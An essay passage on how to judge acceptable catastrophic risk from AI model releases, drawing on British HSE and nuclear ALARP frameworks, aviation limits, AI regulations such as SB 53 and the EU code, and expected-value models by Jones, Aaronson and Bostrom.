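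Two of these conditions plausibly hold in the running example. The estimates differ by a factor of 2,000, which is good evidence that nobody has a reliable probability, and a million deaths is an outcome people can hardly accept. Whether the condition about gains holds depends on the product. If the new model is only a slightly better coding assistant, society loses little by waiting. If it would greatly speed up the search for new medicines, many people would care a great deal about the gain, and the principle would not apply in this form, though the release might still be wrong for other reasons.

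The requirement that dangers be realistic limits the pessimist's veto, since an expert must describe a believable route to catastrophe, not just state a high number. Deciding whether a danger is realistic is itself a rough judgment of probability, as critics can fairly point out, but it is much easier than choosing between 0.01% and 1%. People can agree that a model with strong biological skills might help someone start an epidemic, and that a pocket calculator won't, without agreeing on any figures.

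Hansson offers four informal tests for dangers that nobody has yet identified. A decision-maker should take them more seriously when

- acting is much more uncertain than not acting;
- the technology is new;
- nothing confines its effects to one place or period;
- it interferes with complex systems, such as ecosystems, that people may be unable to restore.

Building a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might conceivably lead to a nuclear war, but not building it might too, so the bridge fails the first test. A genetically altered earthworm that would replace the common one raises more concern on all four tests.

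AI releases differ a good deal on these tests. A small update to a familiar model, which the company runs on its own computers and can switch off, raises few worries about unknown dangers. A model with new abilities raises more, and so does one whose files anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. The first test is the hardest to apply. A developer may say that holding back is just as uncertain, since a rival could release something worse, but it would need evidence that its own restraint makes such a release more likely.

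## How acceptable risk is defined in regulation and law

A developer still needs a limit to compare its estimate with, whether or not the estimate takes account of critics' views. The 0.1% in the running example is only an illustration. Regulators of power stations, chemical plants and aircraft have had to choose real limits, and they also use non-numerical rules to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

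### Kinds of rule

In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, one of the fullest accounts of how a regulator decides which risks are acceptable. It identifies three basic kinds of criterion, which regulators use alone or in combination.

An equity-based criterion is based on the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. It usually sets a numerical limit on the risk to any one person, above which a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits. Regulators who apply it may reason from unrealistic worst cases, which alarms the public and wastes money.

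A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it would prevent. Regulators can give safety more weight by requiring every measure whose cost isn't grossly out of proportion to its benefit. But this kind of rule sets no upper limit on risk, so it permits even a very large risk if no affordable measure would reduce it.

A technology-based criterion requires the best available safety technology, whatever the circumstances. HSE objects that this requirement could force a furniture factory to adopt the clean-room controls of a medicines factory. For AI, the more serious problem is that the best available safeguards may not be good enough. A developer could use all of them and still leave a 1% chance of catastrophe.

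French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB, short for a phrase meaning "overall at least as good". It requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable one already in use. Nobody has to decide how much risk is acceptable in absolute terms, because the public already accepts the existing system.

Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5 in the same way, but the comparison was weaker than the railway one because an existing railway has an accident record, while the earlier model had only a rating. The rule would also have counted against Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged riskier than its previous models. Choosing the baseline for such comparisons is a separate problem.

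### Three bands, with ALARP in the middle

British regulators combine these criteria in a framework with three bands. HSE first published it in 1988, in response to a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

In the top band, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the activity must stop or change unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. HSE suggests that this band begins at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". The bottom band, for "broadly acceptable" risks, covers a chance of one in a million a year or lower for both groups. That is far below the risk of death from all causes, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

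Between these limits a risk is tolerable, meaning that people will put up with it for benefits such as jobs or electricity. They expect someone to assess the risk properly, review it periodically, and keep it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator must therefore keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth. The legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures also applies in the bottom band, although inspectors don't usually press for further measures there.

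ALARP would make a considerable difference in the running example. Suppose the developer could halve its estimated risk, from 0.01% to 0.005%, by adding a safeguard. For a catastrophe that kills a million people, the expected number of lives saved is

1,000,000 × (0.01% − 0.005%) = 50.

If the regulator valued each life at $2 million and treated a cost as grossly disproportionate once it exceeded three times the benefit, the developer would have to add the safeguard if it cost $300 million or less. (The $2 million and the factor of three are invented.) The developer's estimate was a tenth of the illustrative limit, but under ALARP the duty to reduce risk continues below the limit.

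In practice, the upper limits rarely determine whether a risk is acceptable. In 1999–2000, the annual death rate among British construction workers was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. A company that treated the upper limit as its target would expose its workers to much greater risk than most of British industry does.

HSE also describes its figures as guidelines and lets public concern override them. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing companies that run adventure activities for the young. The record showed a low risk of death, but people expected a very high standard of care from anyone who takes charge of children.

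The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, uses the same bands. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, sets an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and a lower limit of 1 in 1,000,000 a year on anyone's risk of death from radiation accidents at a site. Inspectors do not seek further improvements below the lower limit if the estimate is credible. These numbers have no legal force of their own. An old plant above the upper limit may keep running if its operator shows that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term, but inspectors then expect a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible.

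If an operator wants to run a higher risk temporarily, for example during a difficult repair, ONR does not let it justify this solely by citing a numerical estimate, averaging the risk over a longer period, or arguing that the danger will soon pass. The operator must show that it has suitable controls, that it will notice if something goes wrong, and that it has considered how to recover. An AI developer that cited only its 0.01% estimate would not meet this standard.

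Critics of ALARP call it vague and say it encourages excessive caution. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) argued that the government, not individual regulators, should define how much risk is tolerable. In March 2026 ministers promised an independent panel to review how regulators interpret the framework, according to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026). The government will also define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. People in this mature industry still disagree about how strict the framework should be and who should decide, nearly forty years after HSE first published it.

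### Why the units matter

Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that a failure which would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

That does not mean that passengers have a one in a billion chance of dying in each hour of flight. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the figure arises. The overall goal is less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each one can have only a hundredth of the total:

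10<sup>−7</sup> ÷ 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour

The limit of one in a billion therefore applies to a single type of failure. Someone who flies 100 hours a year on an aircraft that only just meets the overall goal has about a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of being in such an accident, which is ten times the level that British regulators call broadly acceptable.

A limit should be stricter if it covers only part of the risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, for which regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and the blast wave. They later replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the earlier total of 90 in a million. An AI company that set a limit of 0.1% each for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would be accepting a total risk of about 0.3%.

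The period a risk limit covers matters, as it does for estimates, because a short one can leave out slow harms. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would suit companies' yearly planning, but point out that a terrorist group might take several years to develop a biological weapon. The estimates in the running example cover deaths within a year of release, so they would not count deaths from an attack the model helped plan if it took place two years later.

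The area a risk limit covers also matters. American nuclear regulators assess the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. An AI model can contribute to harm anywhere, so its risk limit may need to apply worldwide.

### One death and many deaths

Legal limits can apply to *individual risk*, the chance that a given person is killed, or to *societal risk*, the chance that many people are killed in one event. The difference matters for AI because, when the possible catastrophe is very large, releasing a system can meet a limit on individual risk and still be extremely dangerous.

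If the catastrophe in the running example killed a million of the world's eight billion people, each person would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of being among the dead. The annual risk to each person is the probability of the catastrophe divided by 8,000:

| Estimate | Chance of a million deaths | Risk to each person |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.01% | 1 in 80 million |
| First expert | 1% | 1 in 800,000 |
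| Second expert | 20% | 1 in 40,000 |

All three figures are below the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Even a release with a one-in-five chance of causing a million deaths would meet that limit, because the risk is spread over so many people. Few would call that release tolerable, so a developer can't justify a release by pointing out that each person's risk is small.

Regulators therefore often limit societal risk separately. HSE proposes that an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure is based on a political decision about one place, a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

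To extend the limit to larger accidents, one can assume that the acceptable frequency falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths. An accident that kills twice as many people may then happen only half as often. If F is the highest tolerable frequency per year of an accident that kills N or more people, the rule gives

F = (50 × 1/5,000) ÷ N = 0.01 ÷ N

For the eight billion deaths of human extinction, the extended limit F is about 1 in 800 billion a year. If the yearly chance that everyone dies were one in a million, each person's risk would be exactly at the line that HSE calls broadly acceptable, but the societal risk would be 800,000 times the extended limit. For a million deaths, the limit would be 1 in 100 million a year, so the developer's 0.01% would be 10,000 times too high.

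This extrapolates far outside the criterion's range. HSE did not write it for risks of human extinction, and says that it applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

The comparison may also be unfair to AI, because one chemical site benefits far fewer people than a popular AI model. If a release were allowed as much societal risk as 10,000 such sites, the limit would rise to 1 in 80 million for extinction and 1 in 10,000 for a million deaths. The second figure equals the developer's estimate. But 10,000 sites at the limit would together average two accidents a year that each killed 50 or more people, and the public seems very unlikely to accept that.

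Other regulators are especially averse to large accidents, so they think the limit should fall faster than the number of deaths rises. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear rule that divides the limit by the square of the number of deaths, so an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times rarer. Extended to an accident that kills a million people, the rule would allow a probability of at most one in 10<sup>15</sup> a year. No developer could show that it met such a limit, for the same reasons that the physicist's claim about the Large Hadron Collider was hard to believe.

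Limits on societal risk vary widely even for accidents of ordinary size.

| Rule | Deaths in one event | Unacceptable above (per year) | Acceptable below (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK industrial site | 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | – |
| UK nuclear site (2026 draft) | 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

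The last two rows come from a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. For the same number of deaths, the Swiss limits are 100,000 times as strict as the British ones. Many regulators have settled on one in a million a year as an acceptable risk to an individual, but regulators don't agree on a limit for large accidents, so anyone who wants to borrow one for AI can find a limit that supports almost any conclusion.

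British policy is also less strict about societal risk in practice than one would expect from the numbers. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites where major accidents are possible, quotes the principle that judgments of gross disproportion should consider "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Yet according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the regulator does not force companies to reduce a purely societal risk. It expects them to adopt cheap measures voluntarily and to make larger changes when old plant needs replacing. The main concern about AI is this type of risk, where each person's danger is small but very many people could die together.

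### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues examined risk limits in several industries before considering whether AI developers and their regulators should have them too. Their main argument in favour is that a risk limit applies directly to harm, which is what the public cares about. A capability threshold can restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless or leave a dangerous one unrestricted.

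A limit on risk also lets a company compare different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths. When setting capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, a company without such a limit might unknowingly accept ten times as much risk from one as from the other. It could get much of this benefit just by estimating the risks. Regulators also benefit, because they can limit risk without prescribing particular safeguards that may soon be out of date.

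The remaining arguments for risk limits concern how companies behave. A company with a limit has to act on its risk estimates instead of just recording them. If it sets the limit in advance, it also can't decide how much risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate.

But companies then have a reason to adjust the estimate instead of the limit. If the limit is 0.1% and a company's analysts arrive at 0.2%, they may only have to revise one uncertain assumption to pass. Koessler and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. Companies could also make it harder for any one assessor to steer the result by having different people estimate how much a model helps with each stage of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release. The overall estimate could still be wrong if whoever combines the answers mistakenly treats the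 stages as independent.

Their most serious objection to risk thresholds is still that the estimates are unreliable. They say this is partly because companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about potential attackers and society's weak points.

Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has many uses that its developers can neither foresee nor take responsibility for. Koessler and colleagues accept this but conclude only that regulators must specify which harms count. They think limits are most appropriate for single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no downstream company could be held responsible.

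Finally, people disagree about the values involved, such as how much to care about future generations. This is a reason to expect a hard debate, but not a reason to avoid one, since companies already make these choices whenever they release a model. Anyone who sets a limit has to make three trade-offs:

- **Harms against benefits.** Greater benefits can justify a looser limit. Shipping regulators calculated how much benefit should accompany each expected death by looking at aviation, and measured the benefit by company revenue. This would work badly for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.
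- **The cost of safety.** A regulator can loosen the limit when safeguards are expensive. It can also keep a fixed upper limit and consider cost only below it, as ALARP does.
- **Caution under uncertainty.** A strict limit will sometimes block a safe model, and a loose one will sometimes let a dangerous model through. The worse and less reversible the harm, the larger the margin of safety should be.

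For now, Koessler and colleagues want companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, work out how a model could cause harm, and find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a company accepts a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe with a biological weapon. If it expects 20 serious attempts a year to misuse its model and its safeguards stop 95% of them, one attempt a year gets through. To stay within the accepted risk, the model can add at most 0.1 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. If the safeguards stop 99.5%, one attempt gets through every ten years, and the model can add up to a full percentage point. The company could then test whether the model helps people by more than this amount, although such a small effect would be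 difficult to measure.

This method makes the reasoning behind a capability threshold visible, which is an advantage over simply choosing an ability that sounds dangerous. The number of attackers is still uncertain, but people address that uncertainty before the release decision, when they have more time to examine it and less at stake in the answer.

The advice that limits should inform decisions without determining them lets a company that exceeds its limit say that other considerations mattered more. Koessler and colleagues propose a partial remedy, in which exceeding the limit triggers a process, such as further testing by outsiders or a report to the board or the regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. Exceeding the limit then changes who decides whether to release the model. This seems a sensible way to use an unreliable estimate, provided that the new decision-makers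 don't share the company's interest in releasing the model.

More recent work has focused on improving the estimates. Jackson and colleagues compare two approaches, one that estimates the risk of particular scenarios and one that sets thresholds with a Bayesian network. Such a network shows which events make others more or less likely, so it can represent a cyberattack whose later stages depend on the success of earlier ones. Analysts can update it after a test or an incident, but they still need experts to supply many of its probabilities. Jackson and colleagues endorse neither approach and find no consensus on the best method.

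The treaties against chemical and biological weapons prohibit them in all circumstances, without setting an acceptable probability of harm, and some people want similar "red lines" for AI. Compliance with such a ban is easier to check than compliance with a probability limit of one in 100 million. But bans work best when the forbidden thing is easy to recognise, and a general-purpose model that is useful to both doctors and terrorists is harder to classify than a nerve agent.

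Ziosi and colleagues identify unresolved problems without proposing solutions. The criteria they discuss need not be probabilities. Their example of a safety goal is that no single failure should cause loss of life. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule, for example that the failure of one safeguard must not be enough to allow a mass-casualty attack. The developer would not need to know how often its safeguards fail, but it would need good evidence that they don't share a weakness.

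### What AI rules require

Governments have started to require AI developers to define unacceptable risk, but have mostly let them choose the definition. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". The commitments don't specify who decides what is intolerable, but because each company sets its own thresholds, in practice the company does. Companies can also base thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, so they can keep their promise without stating a probability.

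The European Union's AI Act requires that the remaining risk from systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medicine, "is judged to be acceptable". For the most powerful general-purpose models, it requires measures to be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to the low-probability argument. A company that signs it agrees to define criteria for accepting each systemic risk and to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. The criteria are usually measurable tiers of capability, and the company may add estimates of risk. The company makes the judgment first, and the Commission's AI Office can then examine it. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk but does not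 specify them.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, mainly requires transparency. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce such risks, and the state can penalise them if they don't follow it. The law does not set a maximum level of risk, so a company could comply by publishing a very permissive framework and following it.

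The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, prohibiting developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts would have applied this standard much as they decide whether a driver took reasonable care, and a company could not have met it simply by following its own policy. The final amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

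British nuclear operators may also choose their own criteria, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation has a separate set, compares the operator's safety case with them, and can shut a plant down. An operator also needs a licence before it can build or run a plant. Under the AI rules, a developer doesn't need anyone else to agree beforehand that its limit is low enough or that its model meets that limit. Even a regulator's approval may not entitle a company to expose the public to such a risk.

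### Borrowing limits from fields with failure data

The standards of aviation and nuclear power are hard to apply to AI because they developed alongside records of how things fail. Engineers know how often valves stick and pumps break down, so they can combine the failure rates of the parts into an estimate for the whole plant. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers do not assemble an AI model from parts they understand. Its behaviour emerges from training, and there is little historical data about how it goes wrong.

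The objection is a strong argument against copying the numbers. A limit of one in a billion is useful in aviation because engineers can give good reasons to think a design meets it. For an AI model, the same limit might lead a company to produce an impressive calculation that nobody can check. HSE also based its framework partly on what British industries had achieved, and powerful AI has no comparable record.

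Nuclear regulators faced a milder version of this problem. HSE recalls that many experts thought the risks of nuclear power too uncertain to quantify, and that others thought public discussion would only provoke objections. It published its figures anyway because it believed people should have an accurate account of the risks and how industry controls them. Jackson and colleagues trace the method that made such estimates possible to a 1975 American study of reactor safety. The researchers had few serious accidents to study, so they broke an accident down into smaller failures whose probabilities they could estimate. AI developers can do some of this too, but AI systems, unlike reactors, have attackers who look for a sequence of failures that nobody has analysed.

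Another reply is that setting a limit is a value judgment, so a lack of data makes it harder to show that a model meets the limit but does not make a higher risk acceptable. ONR expects operators to offset uncertainty with conservative assumptions, so an operator that knows less has to leave a larger safety margin.

Applied strictly, this reasoning could block every new technology, since none begins with a failure record. Like the precautionary principle, it is most persuasive where there is a realistic route to mass deaths. In those cases, the structure of the older rules is more useful than their numbers. A regulator can set an upper limit on risk that benefits can't override, require further reductions even when the risk is below that limit, and be stricter when more people could die at once, even if it can only describe the limit roughly.

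When the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, ONR also lets inspectors concentrate mainly on the hazard. For accidents that would release large amounts of radiation, it expects operators to show that the sequence of events is physically impossible, or to show with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely. A low estimate is not enough, and operators must also show that there are several separate layers of protection against such an accident. In the running example, an inspector taking this approach would spend less time on whether the risk is 0.01% or 20%, and more on what would prevent a million deaths if the first safeguard failed.

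## Weighing a chance of catastrophe against the benefits

A developer or regulator can apply the expected-value test instead of setting an upper limit on risk. Under this test, a developer may deploy a model if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms and no available alternative does better. An expected harm is the average of the possible harms, each weighted by its probability. A release with a net expected benefit still fails the test if releasing a safer version next month would have a larger one.

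In the running example, where the catastrophe would kill a million people, the developer's estimate of 0.01% amounts to 100 expected deaths, the first expert's 1% to 10,000, and the second's 20% to 200,000. To compare deaths with benefits in money, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses around $10 million for a 40-year-old American. At that value, the expected harm is $1 billion, $100 billion or $2 trillion.

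A popular model might well be worth more than $1 billion to its users, but hardly any single release could be worth $2 trillion. People who disagree about the estimate will therefore also disagree about how large the benefits must be. Only the benefits that the release adds should count, so if people could get nearly the same help from an existing model, a developer can't claim the full value of that help. Whether putting a price on a risk entitles anyone to impose it is a separate question.

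### Eight thousand expected deaths

Häggström applies the test to human extinction. If a new model has a one in a million chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000.

He thinks this is a great many deaths to accept for a single product, and that anyone deciding on a release should weigh the figure very seriously. But he doesn't treat it as proof that the release is wrong, and he doesn't say how large the benefits would have to be to justify it. He hesitates because the reasoning resembles Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Decision theorists still disagree about whether it is valid to multiply a very small probability by a very large outcome.

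The results get stranger when the calculation includes future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated, on conservative assumptions, that 10<sup>16</sup> people could live on Earth in the future. A one in a million chance of losing them all means 10 billion expected deaths, more than the number of people alive today. Some of his other estimates suppose that humanity settles other galaxies or lives on in computers. With those estimates, even a 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of extinction means an expected loss of trillions of lives. Häggström points out that nobody could live by such calculations, because even crossing a street has some tiny chance of starting a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war.

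Bostrom illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fabulous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability he assigns to the mugger keeping his promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

One response is to ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, since a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within a day and doesn't worry about it. The developer's 0.01% equals that cut-off, so a rule like this could dismiss a million deaths. Any cut-off is also arbitrary, and someone can divide a large risk into parts small enough to fall below it.

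Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that every theory of how to value uncertain outcomes must accept at least one of three unattractive conclusions. It must recommend giving up any sure good for a tiny chance of something vastly better, permit passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

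Most of the disagreement about AI doesn't depend on solving this paradox. People fasten their seat belts against risks much smaller than 0.01%, and a million deaths is a large harm but not an astronomical one. The paradox matters to someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a trillion and opposes a release for the sake of people millions of years from now. With a probability that small, as with the dropped pencil discussed earlier, nobody can tell whether going ahead or holding back is more dangerous. Häggström now considers future generations an impractical detour, because he thinks the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act.

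### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that each person should decide what chance of human extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development. He calls this number a Faust parameter, after the scholar in the legend who makes a bargain with the devil, and puts his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson does not think a risk below 2% would justify halting AI development. Aaronson argues that humanity faces so many other threats that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth the danger.

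A 2% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, so the other dangers must be very large for this reason to justify deployment. If the chance of extinction from all other causes were 5% and AI would remove it completely, accepting a 2% risk from AI would make humanity safer. If that chance were 1%, deploying AI would make extinction more likely, and only AI's other benefits could justify it.

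Häggström says only that his own Faust parameter is far above 10<sup>−30</sup> and far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also warns against treating the number as an allowance for each new model, since the risks would add up. The parameter covers only the choice between developing AI and halting development. Someone might accept a 2% risk if the alternative were never to have advanced AI, yet refuse it if five more years of research would cut the risk to 1%.

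A Faust parameter is how much risk a person thinks is worth taking, so it need not change when their estimate of the risk does. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later blog post about the book of that name by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Aaronson credits the two with having seen further ahead than he did and says the least he can do is update. A person who becomes more worried in this way can keep a parameter of 2% and conclude that the actual risk now exceeds it.

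### Growth against extinction

Jones, an economist at Stanford, tries to derive the tolerable risk from assumptions about what people value. In his first model, AI makes the economy grow by g = 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of use carries a probability δ of human extinction. Society chooses how long to run it. It should stop when one more year of growth is no longer worth the lives at risk, which happens when

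v(c) = g/δ.

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts consumption per person at about $40,000, which makes v roughly 6. This value rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. If δ is 1%, then g/δ is 10, and society should use the AI until v rises from 6 to 10. If δ is 2%, then g/δ is only 5, and society should never start. Jones says he made up both values of δ to show how sensitive the answer is.

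How quickly v rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit. With δ at 1% and γ at 1, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, the best plan is to run it for four and a half years, which makes people 57% richer and carries a 4% risk.

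Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the moment society adopts the AI. If U is the total wellbeing of everyone over time, with later years discounted, the highest tolerable risk is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

He calculates this for 10% growth and for a "singularity", an extreme case in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. He also considers a case in which AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

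| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, if a year of life at today's standard of living is worth 6 units, a year with unlimited consumption is worth only 7. Someone who would otherwise stay as rich as today should therefore accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of death in exchange for unlimited consumption. People will get richer without AI too, at an assumed 2% a year, which halves the tolerable risk to about 7%.

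The model puts no such ceiling on the value of longer life. Jones says that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both concern whether people are alive, which is why medical progress raises the tolerable risk so much. A developer that relies on this result has to show that its AI would lengthen lives.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the tolerable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate cuts the tolerable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a longer and more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the tolerable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future generations would live longer too. The second result partly reflects the assumption of a constant birth rate, which means lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler version with a fixed number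 of births each year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

Jones, who published the paper in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, doesn't claim to settle whether society should shut AI down. He acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse, so they would tolerate less risk. His calculations also leave out the possibility of making AI safer before using it.

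Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses in *The AI Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A correction in August 2025 reported that the code had found a local optimum instead of the global one, and that pausing was optimal in some cases. Other economic models favour stopping altogether. The newsletter Faster, Please! interpreted *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, as a case for shutting down transformative AI.

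A developer can't use Jones's percentages as risk limits for its next model. They apply to an AI that makes the economy grow by at least 10% a year, and the highest ones mostly assume that it also doubles life expectancy. A somewhat better assistant would bring far smaller benefits.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches much higher figures than Jones by starting from longer lives. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch increases life expectancy when

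(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97.1%.

More generally, let m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> the quality of life. The launch is then worthwhile if

x < 1 − q<sub>0</sub>m<sub>1</sub>/(q<sub>1</sub>m<sub>0</sub>).

If life afterwards were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years and did not improve the quality of life, the limit would fall to 33.3%.

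Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers the comparison with a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die eventually without some medical breakthrough. The patient may still want to wait for a better surgeon, so Bostrom next asks how long humanity should wait if safety research reduces the risk at a steady rate r. Starting from a risk of p<sub>0</sub>, the best delay is

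t* = (1/r) × ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r)/(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)],

or no delay if this is negative. The delays below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column follows from the equation, and gives the level to which the risk must fall before a launch is best.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Launch once risk is at or below |
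|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | 97.1% |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 69.3% |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 18.6% |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |

In Bostrom's model, a 97% risk of catastrophe is tolerable only if the choice is between launching now and never launching. If research halves the risk each year, the tolerable risk is 3.4%, even though people's values are the same in both cases, because they can launch later with much better odds.

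The results also change if people care less about distant years. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the highest chance of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97.1% to about 44%, since most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much. Bostrom also considers that an extra decade may matter less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. He models this with a mild curvature of 0.26, taken from health economics, which lengthens most delays only slightly.

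That choice matters a great deal, because few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Someone with 40 years left who valued 80 years twice as much would be indifferent between taking the bet and declining it. If a person values life after a launch k times as much as the life they would otherwise have, the highest risk they should accept is 1 − 1/k. Bostrom's 97.1% corresponds to a k of 35. The limit is 50% for someone who thinks 1,400 years only twice as good as 40, and 9% for someone who thinks it only 10% better.

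Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to study. In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If the initial risk is 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. Where developers can also speed up the earlier research, the best strategy in the model is usually to do so and save the pause for when the system is finished.

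### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this restriction and leaves the interests of future generations for later work, but it greatly changes the answer. About 62 million people die each year. Even if superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, delaying it by a year would save lives on balance if the delay reduced the chance of extinction for the 8 billion people alive now by more than 62 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.8 percentage points. If 10<sup>16</sup> future people count equally, a reduction of about one in 160 million is enough.

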